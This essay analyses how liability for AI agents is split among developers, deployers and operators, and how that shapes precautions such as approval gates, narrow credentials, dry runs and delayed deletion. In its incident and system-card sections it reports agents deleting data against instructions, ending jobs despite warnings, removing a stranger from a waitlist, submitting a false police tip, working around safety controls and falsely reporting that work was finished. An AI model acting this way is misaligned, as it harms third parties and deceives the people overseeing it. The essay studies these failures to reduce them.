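# How Liability Is Divided Among AI Developers, Deployers and Operators, and What This Does to Caution About Irreversible Actions

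## The parties behind an AI agent and the ways the law makes them pay

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. Usually a large language model chooses the steps, and ordinary software tools (a database query, a browser, a payment service) carry them out. Under civil liability law, courts order one party to compensate another for a loss. Several firms help build and run an agent. If it deletes a stranger's files, sends money to the wrong account or publishes something confidential, a court or a contract has to determine which of them pays and how much.

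In a resolution asking for an EU law on AI liability, the European Parliament (2020) said that liability both entitles the harmed person to compensation and gives everyone else an economic reason to avoid causing harm. The second role matters a great deal for an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can undo except at a cost close to the harm itself, because compensation does not bring back deleted records. Liability can help earlier, when a firm is deciding whether to build in a safeguard, since that decision depends partly on how much of the compensation the firm expects to pay.

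### The supply chain of one agent

Several parties are involved when an AI agent clears unused files out of cloud storage for small businesses. One company, the developer, trained the language model and sells access to it. Another, the deployer, built the agent by writing its instructions, connecting the model to storage accounts and giving it permission to delete files, and now sells the clean-up as a service. The operator gives the agent its tasks and supervises it from day to day. Here the deployer's own staff do this, though a client could do it instead. A cloud provider stores the files and executes the delete commands. Some of the files are records that belong to the clients' own customers, who have no contract with the developer or the deployer and have probably never heard of either. These customers are the third parties, and they bear the loss if the agent empties the wrong folder.

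Real chains are often longer. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened over 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives to study the question, and the resulting paper, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), lists model developers, tooling providers, platform providers, system providers, deployers, end users and third parties. It separates the firm that builds an agent from the firm that uses one in its business; "deployer" here covers both, since in the storage case they are the same company. An annex to the paper sets out what each party can and cannot control. Fitted to the roles above, it comes to this:

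| Role | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safety testing, guardrails inside the model | How others configure, prompt and use the agent |
| Deployer | Tools, permissions to read, write or delete, approval steps, choice of use | The model's underlying behaviour |
| Operator | Tasks, monitoring, approval of proposed actions | Design flaws, outages of outside tools |
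| Tool or cloud provider | How the tool works, access limits, security | When the agent calls the tool, and why |
| Third party | Very little | Every decision in the chain |

The developer can train a model to ask before it deletes anything, but cannot tell which folders matter to whom. The deployer knows that, or could find out, but cannot retrain the model. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary of a recent English legal statement, likewise says that no single actor sees the whole chain. One firm can therefore rarely provide a safeguard against deletion alone, and the best arrangement may need contributions from two.

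One firm can hold several roles. A developer that sells its own finished agent is also the deployer, and a company that builds an agent for internal use is both deployer and operator. Far fewer companies develop the underlying models than build or use agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rest on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Its selection leaned towards large general-purpose products, so the share may be lower among specialised agents. Careful or careless behaviour trained into one of those models therefore appears in many products. This is one reason *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks are better handled once, in the model, than by asking every downstream firm to build overlapping safeguards.

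The terms for these parties are used inconsistently, especially "operator". In the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an "operator" is any of six parties, including the provider, the deployer, the importer and the distributor. The European Parliament wanted to distinguish a "frontend operator", who has some control over the risk and benefits from running the system, from a "backend operator", who continuously defines its features and supplies data and essential support. The frontend operator is close to the deployer or operator of the storage agent, and the backend operator could well be its developer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses "operators" for the businesses and individuals that build on its models, meaning deployers. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale of autonomy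 on which "operator" is one of five roles that a user can play.

The meaning of "deployer" also varies. Under the AI Act, it means anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. Yesiltuna (2026) notes that an earlier version of the Act called this party the "user". The firm that built the storage agent and sells it under its own name would be a "provider" under the Act. From here on, we use these terms as in the storage case and note any source that uses them differently.

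### What a victim can claim

A customer whose records have disappeared will not have a useful contract to enforce. IMDA explains that under the doctrine of privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. The customer is not a party to any contract between the developer and the deployer. The customer may have a contract with the small business that held the records, but that business neither built nor ran the agent. The customer must therefore rely mostly on tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

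The usual claim in tort is negligence, under which a defendant is liable for harm only if its failure to take reasonable care caused that harm, however bad the result. In common-law countries such as England and Singapore, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. A claimant suing the storage deployer would argue that any careful firm would have kept deleted files recoverable for a while.

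That outcome could realistically happen with agents. IMDA's group considered a hypothetical case in which a personal assistant agent, told to book a popular class at midnight, finds that the cloud service holding its user's details is down. The agent hacks the service, causing further downtime and exposing strangers' data. The group thought this could have happened even if every party in the chain had taken reasonable care. Enyo Law reports that when nobody is at fault and nobody gave a contractual warranty, English law generally leaves the loss with the victim.

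Under strict liability, the claimant still has to connect the defendant to the harm, but the defendant cannot escape liability by showing that it behaved reasonably. The text that the European Parliament asked for would have applied this rule to operators of high-risk AI systems. Neither due diligence nor the system's autonomy would have excused an operator, and the only exception was *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event. Some of the lawyers in Singapore objected that such a rule treats a firm that invested in testing and guardrails the same as one that did not. That is true for any single accident, but over many years the firm with better guardrails has fewer accidents to pay for.

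Product liability is a form of strict liability for makers and sellers of defective products. The claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness, so the dispute is about the product rather than the firm's conduct. These rules apply to software only if it counts as a product. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that sets out how English law applies to new technology. The Taskforce interprets the English statute as currently covering AI only inside physical goods such as robots, which would exclude the storage agent. The EU's revised directive does cover software, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

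An employer is also liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer itself did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability. Whittaker reports that the taskforce rejected extending it to AI agents in English law, although agents do work that employees used to do, because an AI system is not a legal person and commits no wrong of its own for which somebody else could be liable. The rule still applies to human staff. If an engineer at the storage deployer carelessly switches off the recovery period and records are lost, the deployer pays for the engineer's negligence.

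### How the defendants share the bill

Suppose the lost records are worth 1,000,000 to the customers, and a court finds both the developer and the deployer liable. The rules that govern how much the customers can collect from each firm are different from those that govern how much each firm ends up paying after the two settle accounts with each other.

Under joint and several liability, the customers may collect the whole 1,000,000 from either firm, and would probably pick whichever is easier to sue and better able to pay. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the customers have to pursue both. If one firm is bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the solvent firm cover the missing share, while under several liability the customers go without it.

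A firm that has paid the victims can usually recover part of the money from the others who were liable. This is called recourse, or in English law a claim for contribution. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives an example from the taskforce's statement, in which a hospital trust buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust owes the patient a duty that it cannot delegate, so it cannot defend itself by blaming the developer. It would probably pay the patient first, then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute.

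In the storage case, suppose the deployer pays the full 1,000,000 and a court later sets the developer's share at 40%, a percentage invented for this example. The developer then pays the deployer 400,000, leaving the deployer with a loss of 600,000. It is uncertain how a court would actually set the shares. The European Parliament proposed dividing the loss by each operator's degree of control over the risk, and the discussion at IMDA also treated control as relevant. But the evidence would be technical and the proceedings slow, so the Singapore group considered having one party pay first and settling the shares afterwards. Britain already does something similar for self-driving cars. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), the insurer compensates the injured person promptly, then recovers the money from the manufacturer or software developer responsible. *Data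 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that no legal regime yet apportions responsibility among the parties behind an agent, and that no court has ruled on an agent's act as such.

Contracts can then change how the firms split the loss. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's liability. If the deployer had agreed to indemnify the developer for claims arising from the service, it would have to repay the developer's 400,000 and would bear the entire loss. If the developer had indemnified the deployer instead, the developer would bear it all. Either way, the customers receive 1,000,000, provided the firm they sue can pay, because an agreement between two firms does not reduce what either owes to an outsider. Whittaker reports that contract will generally be the main basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain, so a firm's final bill may depend more on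 these agreements than on the shares a court sets.

A firm's caution should also depend on what it pays in the end, after any reimbursement. A deployer that expects to pay victims in full and recover everything from the developer has little financial reason to spend on safeguards, beyond avoiding the trouble of being sued. A developer can have a strong reason to spend on them even if no victim ever sues it, provided that recourse or an indemnity requires it to reimburse the deployer.

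### The storage example in figures

Suppose a wrongful permanent deletion would cause harm of 1,000,000, in any currency, and has a 2% chance of happening each year when neither firm takes a precaution. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, or 20,000 a year.

The developer can halve the probability by spending 4,000 a year on training the model to be careful with deletions and on a default approval gate, which requires the agent to get a person's consent before it deletes. The deployer can halve the probability by spending 3,000 a year on delaying deletion, so that anyone can restore a file for a set period after the agent removes it. The two precautions work independently, so together they cut the probability from 2% to 0.5%.

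| Precautions taken | Yearly probability | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Developer's only | 1% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| Deployer's only | 1% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 |
| Both | 0.5% | 5,000 | 7,000 | 12,000 |

The total is lowest when both firms act, so both precautions are worth taking, but the second removes less expected harm than the first. Either precaution alone removes 10,000 of expected harm. Once the deployer has delayed deletion, the developer's precaution removes only another 5,000 and costs 4,000, a net gain of 1,000. If the harm were below 800,000, or the developer's precaution cost more than 5,000, delayed deletion alone would be cheapest. When the developer has already acted, the deployer's precaution also removes 5,000 but costs only 3,000, a net gain of 2,000.

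These figures are simplified. The 1,000,000 is everything the customers lose, whether or not a court would award all of it, and the cost of each precaution includes inconvenience to users, such as time spent answering approval requests. Real safeguards may fail together, which would make the pair worth less than the table shows.

The last column shows the total cost to everyone, which neither firm pays in full. When the records disappear, the customers lose 1,000,000, but the developer and the deployer lose only what a liability rule, a contract or an unhappy client makes them pay. Without those payments, each firm's cheapest choice is to do nothing, and the total cost is 20,000 instead of 12,000. The question is which liability rules lead both firms to act.

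## Precautions against irreversible actions and who can take them

In the storage example, the developer and the deployer each had one precaution. Firms that build and run real agents have at least seven to choose from, and each works against only some kinds of harm. A backup will restore deleted records, but it won't help a patient after an agent has emailed their medical history to a stranger. The right precaution therefore depends on what people can still undo once the agent has acted.

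### What people can undo

| Can anyone undo it? | Examples | What it still costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | An edit to a document that keeps its earlier versions | A few minutes of someone's time |
| At a cost | A refundable payment, a computing job that someone has to run again | Fees, delay, and whatever went wrong in the meantime |
| Not at all | Deletion of the only copy of a file, disclosure of a secret, physical injury | The whole harm |

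A rough test of an action's reversibility is to compare the cost of repairing the damage with the harm from leaving it unrepaired. If losing a set of records would cost their owners 1,000,000 and an engineer can restore them for 500, the deletion is almost fully reversible. If restoring them takes 950,000 of forensic work on damaged disks, the deletion counts as irreversible, even though recovery is possible in principle.

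The same command, given to the same agent running the same model, can fall into any of the three rows. Deleting a file is harmless if the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, loses a day's work if the only other copy dates from last night, and destroys the file permanently if there is no other copy. TinyFish's *Commit distance* adds that reversibility also depends on things outside the firm, such as the other party to a deal, the systems that clear payments and the available means of repair. A card payment usually has a refund process behind it, but nobody can reverse a typical cryptocurrency transfer, so the sender recovers the money only if the recipient returns it.

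Somebody also has to notice the mistake while it can still be fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance each day that someone notices a missing file. The chance of noticing within a 30-day recovery period is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Within 90 days it is about 99%, so tripling the period cuts the share of permanent losses from about 21% to 1%. Third parties will probably take longer to notice, since many of them do not know that the agent exists.

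### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how many of AI agents' actions are irreversible. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are requests from a model to a piece of software, for example to run a command or send a message. The calls came from customers' use of Anthropic's models, and a Claude model classified each one from its context. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, made 80% of the calls, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share with a person involved is probably lower, because manual checks showed that the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

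Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, many tasks can include one, because agents make many calls per task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), though they are surely concentrated in certain tasks. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and its long runs of file edits add many harmless calls to the total. The share is presumably much higher for an agent that answers customers or pays invoices.

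However, most irreversible actions are what the user wanted, such as an email sent to the right customer. The 0.8% therefore measures how often a mistake would be permanent, not how often agents make mistakes. The researchers also judged each call in isolation, so they could have missed harm that builds up over several steps. Some of the calls were probably simulations or safety tests, and all the calls came from one developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

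### Training the model to pause or ask

A developer can train a model to stop before a destructive step. Its staff build practice tasks in which the quickest solution involves something like a deletion, then reward the model more for asking first than for going ahead. A deployer can only write "ask before deleting" into the agent's instructions, which takes less work but is less effective. But training affects every product built on the model, so a deployer whose agent works on disposable test data gets the same interruptions as one whose agent handles medical records.

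Anthropic trains its models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the model asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When the model stopped work, it did so to get approval or confirmation before acting in only 11% of cases, and to offer the user a choice of approaches in 35%. The researchers warn that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

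Developers also test models for destructive behaviour and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, includes two such tests. One uses simulated systems, where a destructive command does no real damage. The other gives the model transcripts of real work that Anthropic's staff did with Claude Code and has it generate the next steps afresh.

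The results differ greatly between the two tests. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, Mythos Preview had a total failure rate of 0.8% in the simulated systems, against 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In the Claude Code test, its destructive rate was 18–25%, against 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those higher rates come from a condition called prefill, in which testers usually write the opening of the model's response and the model continues it. This deliberately starts the model in a difficult position, so the rates should not be read as the share of real sessions that end in destruction. Still, the newer model did much better than an older one on both tests, which suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour a good deal. A deployer cannot learn its own product's failure rate from a system card, because the rate depends so heavily on the situation.

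Training has not eliminated the problem in later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching a model to recognise destructive actions is not enough to prevent them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the new model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. However, the model accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, which is a weakness in a model that is supposed to wait for permission. Monitoring inside the company caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions,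 but a large deployer may run many millions of completions, so even a rate this low could produce many cases.

### Approval gates and the people who answer them

With an approval gate, the deployer lists the kinds of action that need consent, so the gate does not rely on the model to recognise danger. When the agent proposes a listed action, the deployer's software holds the request, shows it to the operator and carries it out only if the operator approves. The operator can often switch the gate off. GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, by default prevents its cloud agent from merging its own changes into a project, but TinyFish notes that a customer's administrators can remove this restriction.

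The main drawback of requiring an operator's approval is the wait. If an agent performs 1,000 actions and the operator needs ten seconds to consider each request, approving every action would take 2.8 hours. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, approving only those would take 80 seconds.

Software has to pick out the right eight actions. If it also flags 5% of the harmless ones by mistake, the operator sees about 58 requests, about 50 of them false alarms. People who see that many false alarms tend to start approving requests without checking them. A cruder rule avoids having to judge consequences. GitLab, another code platform, sets its controls by whether a request reads, writes or deletes.

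Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users approve actions individually less often as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

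Anthropic sells this product and would benefit from lighter rules, but its argument is reasonable for edits that a user can reverse. It is much weaker for irreversible actions. An attentive user can stop a bad edit halfway and restore the earlier version, but deleting a file or sending an email may take less than a second, so oversight that begins after the action starts is usually too late.

It is also hard to tell from the figures how often operators leave the approval gate on but approve requests without reading them, because a careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one. A deployer could estimate how common this is by inserting harmless test requests that a careful reader would refuse, though this would annoy its customers.

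Some deployers now use a second model to answer most requests for approval. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, lets many commands run without review because they are on a list of permitted commands or confined to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can do little damage. A classifier reviews the few that remain. When Cursor tested the classifier repeatedly on the same case, a mixed result, such as six approvals and four refusals, usually meant that the written policy or prompt was unclear. Claude Code has a comparable "auto mode", which substantially reduces the risk of reckless behaviour but does not eliminate it, according to *Claude Code*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview card. Unlike people, a classifier reads every request it receives, but one with a blind spot will make the same mistake for every customer.

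### Narrow credentials and dry runs

Narrow credentials can prevent a harmful action even when both the model and the operator make a mistake. A credential is the key that a service checks before carrying out a command. If the storage deployer gives its agent a key for reading and moving files but not for deleting them, the cloud provider's software will refuse any deletion. The operator may be able to narrow the key further, such as to one client's folders or to payments below 200. This works only if the cloud provider offers permissions this fine. Narrow keys also take time to set up, and tasks stop halfway when the agent lacks a permission, so busy staff are tempted to hand over a key that opens everything.

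*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents with very few limits of this kind. The agents had email accounts, storage and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines, and they could edit their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The eleven case studies include destructive commands and disclosures of sensitive information. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study cannot give a failure rate.

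Giving an agent too few tools can be risky. In one case, an agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its entire email client, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. A deployer that removes a delete function should consider which more drastic methods the agent could still use. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. An operator who wants to know whether a file still exists has to check the storage directly rather than ask the agent.

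In a dry run, software lists what a command would change without changing anything. The deployer can require the agent to do this before any bulk deletion, and a person or a simple program then compares the list with what the task should involve. This comparison would catch, for example, a clean-up meant to remove 40 temporary files that instead lists 12,000 client records. The precaution adds a step to every task and works only with tools whose makers provide a preview. It fails if the list isn't checked or if the data changes before the real command runs. It also helps little with messages to other people, because a preview can show the text but not what the recipient will do with it.

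### Making mistakes recoverable

Delayed deletion, backups and transactions are meant for mistakes that other precautions fail to prevent. With delayed deletion, the agent's command only hides the file, and a separate timer erases it after, say, 30 days. The deployer usually decides whether to use delayed deletion, although the cloud provider may have to supply it.

Storage is cheap, so the more serious drawback of keeping deleted data for a set period may be the loss of privacy. People may have a legal right to have their data erased promptly when they ask, and data that a company keeps can still leak. The precaution fails if the period ends before anyone notices the mistake, or if the agent's key also lets it empty the recycle bin. A similar delay works for some other actions, such as holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or scheduling transfers for the next morning. Holding an email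 is one of the few ways to make a disclosure reversible, and it works only until the email is sent.

Separate backups are copies kept in an account that the agent's credentials cannot access. The deployer or operator pays for them, and the model's developer has no control over them. A nightly backup limits the loss to work done since the previous night. Backups can fail if the same credentials give access to both the original and the copy, or if nobody has tested the restore procedure before an emergency.

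A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The database keeps the old version while the agent works, a program checks the result, and the database then commits the changes or discards them. The deployer has to set up the agent's work this way, on a database that supports transactions. Other users may have to wait while the agent's unfinished changes lock the records they need. Rolling back a transaction also undoes only the changes in the database. If the agent sends an email halfway through, the rollback does not recall it, and a payment to an outside firm has to be refunded separately.

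The ability to undo actions can make an agent more useful as well as safer. Chen and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of language-model agents that repair faults in cloud services. If an attempted repair leaves the service worse than before, the system undoes it and tries something else. On two benchmarks, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to its being able to experiment safely. A deployer might well pay for such a system even without the threat of liability, because it would improve the deployer's own service.

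### Four incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported publicly that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, after he had told it to make no further changes. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

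Replit was the deployer and Lemkin the operator. Replit could have prevented the deletion by giving the agent credentials for a test database only. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced a separation between test and live databases. Lemkin's precaution was a written instruction, which the agent did not follow. A rollback restored the records, but the agent's false answer about rollback could have led Lemkin to abandon them.

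*Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the system card, describes a similar case inside Anthropic. A user asked Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, and it ended every evaluation job on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful. Anthropic was the developer, deployer and operator, and it bore the loss itself. Staff could presumably run the jobs again, so this case belongs in the "at a cost" row. A credential limited to the one job would have kept the model from ending the others, and a dry run would have shown the full list of jobs beforehand.

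In August 2026, an AI agent harmed an outsider while trying to book an Australian fitness class for its user. ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes how a man known as Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, whether it could move him up a gym's waiting list. The agent removed another customer from the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked it to undo this, it replied that it could not add the person back. The gym's staff probably could have, so the action was irreversible for the agent and Andrew but perhaps not for the gym. The story depends largely on Andrew's own account, and many readers doubted it because he works for a firm that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises the government on cyber security, took it seriously enough to publish guidance the next day. ASD (2026) recommends that a person review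 and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other users may be affected.

Pan, Swaroop and colleagues ask in *Position* who is best able to prevent harms from agents, and the gym case has several plausible answers. Andrew set up the agent and gave it its tasks, so he was the operator and also did much of a deployer's work. An approval gate asking him whether to remove a stranger from the list would have let him refuse. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told ACS that the newest models from leading developers usually refuse to do this sort of thing, which would make the choice of model a safeguard. The easiest fix was probably at the booking service, which should not let any customer's account cancel a stranger's place. That fix would have protected the stranger from a malicious person as well as from a badly supervised agent.

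On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page had given no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records, that nobody forwarded it to the police, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days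 after the submission.

Anthropic controlled every layer on its side. It could have given the model a browser that reads pages but cannot submit forms, or tested it on saved copies of the pages, and either would have stopped the tip. It has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Anthropic writes in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and related cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right, but in Philadelphia the impact was small largely because the tip was marked as spam, which Anthropic had nothing to do with. Had a detective acted on the tip, a prompt correction could have limited the wasted work, but the correction took 81 days, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

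Lemkin and Anthropic's staff suffered losses from agents they had chosen to use. They could see what had happened, and Lemkin could complain to his supplier or take his business elsewhere. A deployer has commercial reasons to prevent such losses even if nobody can sue. The person on the gym's waiting list may never have learned why they lost their place, and the police learned about the tip only because Anthropic told them. Neither was dealing with the agent as a customer of the firms behind it or had any say over its permissions, so those commercial reasons do little to protect people in their position.

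## How dividing liability changes each party's care

The total cost in the storage example is lowest when the developer trains the model to be careful with deletions and the deployer delays them. But each firm controls only its own precaution, and weighs the cost of that precaution against its own expected bill. Economists have a standard model of this problem. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia survey of liability rules, name Brown (1973) as one of the first to model the chance of an accident as depending on the care of two parties. Brown's parties were an injurer and a victim, but the same algebra applies to two firms that together endanger a third party.

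### The model

Let x be the amount that the developer spends on care each year, and y the amount that the deployer spends. The chance of a wrongful deletion is p(x, y), which falls as either amount rises, and H is the harm that a deletion causes. The total cost to everyone, victims included, is

x + y + p(x, y)H

The developer's spending on care is at the best level when one more unit of money would prevent exactly one unit of expected harm. Extra care saves more than it costs only below that level. In symbols, −pₓH = 1, where pₓ is the change in the probability of harm when x rises by one unit (negative, because care lowers it). The deployer's condition is the same with y in place of x.

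Suppose the law makes the developer pay a fixed share s of the loss. The developer will choose x to minimise x + s·p(x, y)H, and will stop adding care when −s·pₓH = 1, or −pₓH = 1/s. With a half share, it stops when one more unit of money spent on care would still prevent two units of expected harm. With a one-fifth share, as in a chain of five equally liable firms, it stops when one more unit would still prevent five. Schäfer and Schönenberger derive this result for an injurer and a victim who divide a loss in fixed fractions, and conclude that both have too little incentive to take care. Two firms that divide a loss have the same problem, because they cannot both bear 100% of it.

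### The storage example under shared strict liability

Suppose both firms are strictly liable and each pays half of the customers' losses. Each figure below is a firm's spending on its own precaution plus half of the expected harm.

| Precautions taken | Developer's cost | Deployer's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Developer's only | 9,000 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
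| Deployer's only | 5,000 | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Both | 6,500 | 5,500 | 12,000 |

If the deployer has already delayed deletion, the developer's training would cut the expected harm by 5,000. The developer would save only half of that, 2,500, and the training costs 4,000, so it does nothing. If the developer has already acted, the deployer would also save 2,500 by delaying deletion, but the delay costs 3,000, so it does nothing. But if neither firm has acted, either one would save 5,000 by taking its precaution, which is more than the precaution costs.

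There are therefore two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own decision. In one, only the developer takes care, and in the other, only the deployer does. Each firm would rather leave the precautions to the other. The developer has an advantage because it usually releases its model before the deployer builds the agent, so it can leave out the training, knowing that the deployer will then find it worthwhile to delay deletion. The resulting equilibrium is the cheaper of the two, at 13,000, which is still 1,000 more than the cost with both precautions. If neither firm can tell what the other has done, each may assume that the other has taken care, and customers could end up with no protection.

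No other split would lead both parties to take precautions, because the shares they need add up to 140% of the loss. The developer will add its precaution to the deployer's only if it bears at least 80%, since 80% of 5,000 is 4,000. The deployer will add its own only if it bears at least 60%. If a court assigned the developer 80% to encourage it, only the developer would take its precaution, and the total cost would be 14,000.

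In *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), Kornhauser and Revesz summarise their related result for shares that depend on what each party did. Two firms dump hazardous waste in one landfill, and the harm grows faster than the amount of waste. They split the damages in proportion to what each dumped. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is the square of the total waste. If each firm dumps 10 units, the harm is 400 and each pays 200. If one firm dumps an eleventh unit, the harm rises by 41 to 441, but that firm's bill rises by only 31. The other firm pays the remaining 10 although it did nothing different. Both firms therefore dump too much.

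Kornhauser and Revesz also describe Miceli and Segerson's 1991 proposal to charge each firm for the additional harm its own conduct causes. The two payments then add up to more than the victim lost. In the storage case, making each firm pay the full 1,000,000 after every accident would lead both firms to take their precautions, but a court would have to decide who receives the second million.

The firms could also solve the problem by contract. If only the deployer is taking care, it could pay the developer 2,000 a year to train the model, and each would be 500 better off. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, point out that such bargaining works if it is frictionless and everyone is well informed, but that the parties in an AI supply chain know different things about the system. There is also a free-rider problem. Training protects every deployer that uses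 the model, so each would prefer that the others pay for it. The firms have something to bargain over only because the law makes them pay for the customers' losses.

### The example under negligence

Now suppose the rule is negligence, and the court correctly decides that reasonable care requires training by the developer and delayed deletion by the deployer. If only one firm omits its precaution, that firm pays the whole loss. If both do, they split it.

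The developer can spend 4,000 on training and owe nothing, or skip the training and expect to pay 10,000 (a 1% chance of owing 1,000,000). The deployer can spend 3,000 on care and owe nothing, or skip it and also expect to pay 10,000. If both firms are careless, they split an expected bill of 20,000, so each still expects to pay 10,000. Each firm therefore does better by taking care whatever the other does, and the total cost falls to 12,000.

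A negligence rule leads both firms to take precautions because each could otherwise have to pay for the whole loss. A firm that takes care pays nothing under negligence, whereas under shared strict liability it still pays half of a smaller expected loss. But accidents still happen with a probability of 0.5% a year, and since neither firm was careless, customers bear the expected loss of 5,000 themselves, which makes them worse off in that respect than under strict liability.

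Kornhauser and Revesz use a milder version of the rule, in which a careless party pays only for the harm that due care would have prevented. In the storage case, half of the deletions that happen when one precaution is missing would have happened even with both in place, so a firm that alone is careless expects to pay 5,000 rather than 10,000, which is still more than either precaution costs. If both firms were careless, they would together owe 15,000 a year and save 7,000 on precautions, so at least one of them would do better by taking care. Kornhauser and Revesz use the same reasoning to show that the only equilibrium is for everyone to take care.

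This result depends on joint and several liability. Under several liability, a careless firm pays only its own share even when the other firm was careful, and the victim cannot recover the rest. With equal shares, the careless firm in the storage case would expect to pay 2,500, the same as under shared strict liability, and only one precaution would still be worth taking.

| Rule | Expected payment a firm avoids by adding the second precaution | Developer (cost 4,000) | Deployer (cost 3,000) |
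|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, equal shares | 2,500 | Omits it | Omits it |
| Negligence, careless firm pays the whole loss | 10,000 | Takes it | Takes it |
| Negligence, careless firm pays for the preventable harm | 5,000 | Takes it | Takes it |
| Negligence, careless firm pays half of the preventable harm | 2,500 | Omits it | Omits it |

The last row assumes that the court gives a share of the loss to a firm that did nothing wrong. That makes sense for a landfill, where a court can divide the harm by how much waste each firm contributed. A court that divides the loss by fault would assign all of it to the careless firm, and several liability would then work as well as joint and several liability.

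Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect as long as both firms can pay. If either firm might be insolvent, neither rule is always better.

### When the victim might lose in court

The storage example has so far assumed that the customers win every case they deserve to win. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a claimant who has a 50% chance of winning against each of two equally responsible defendants. With those odds, the customers' expected recovery under several liability is 500,000, because they have an even chance of collecting half of the loss from each firm. Under joint and several liability, they collect the whole loss if they win against either firm. If the two outcomes are independent, they have a 25% chance of losing both cases, so their expected recovery is 750,000. Each firm's expected payment then rises from 250,000 to 375,000.

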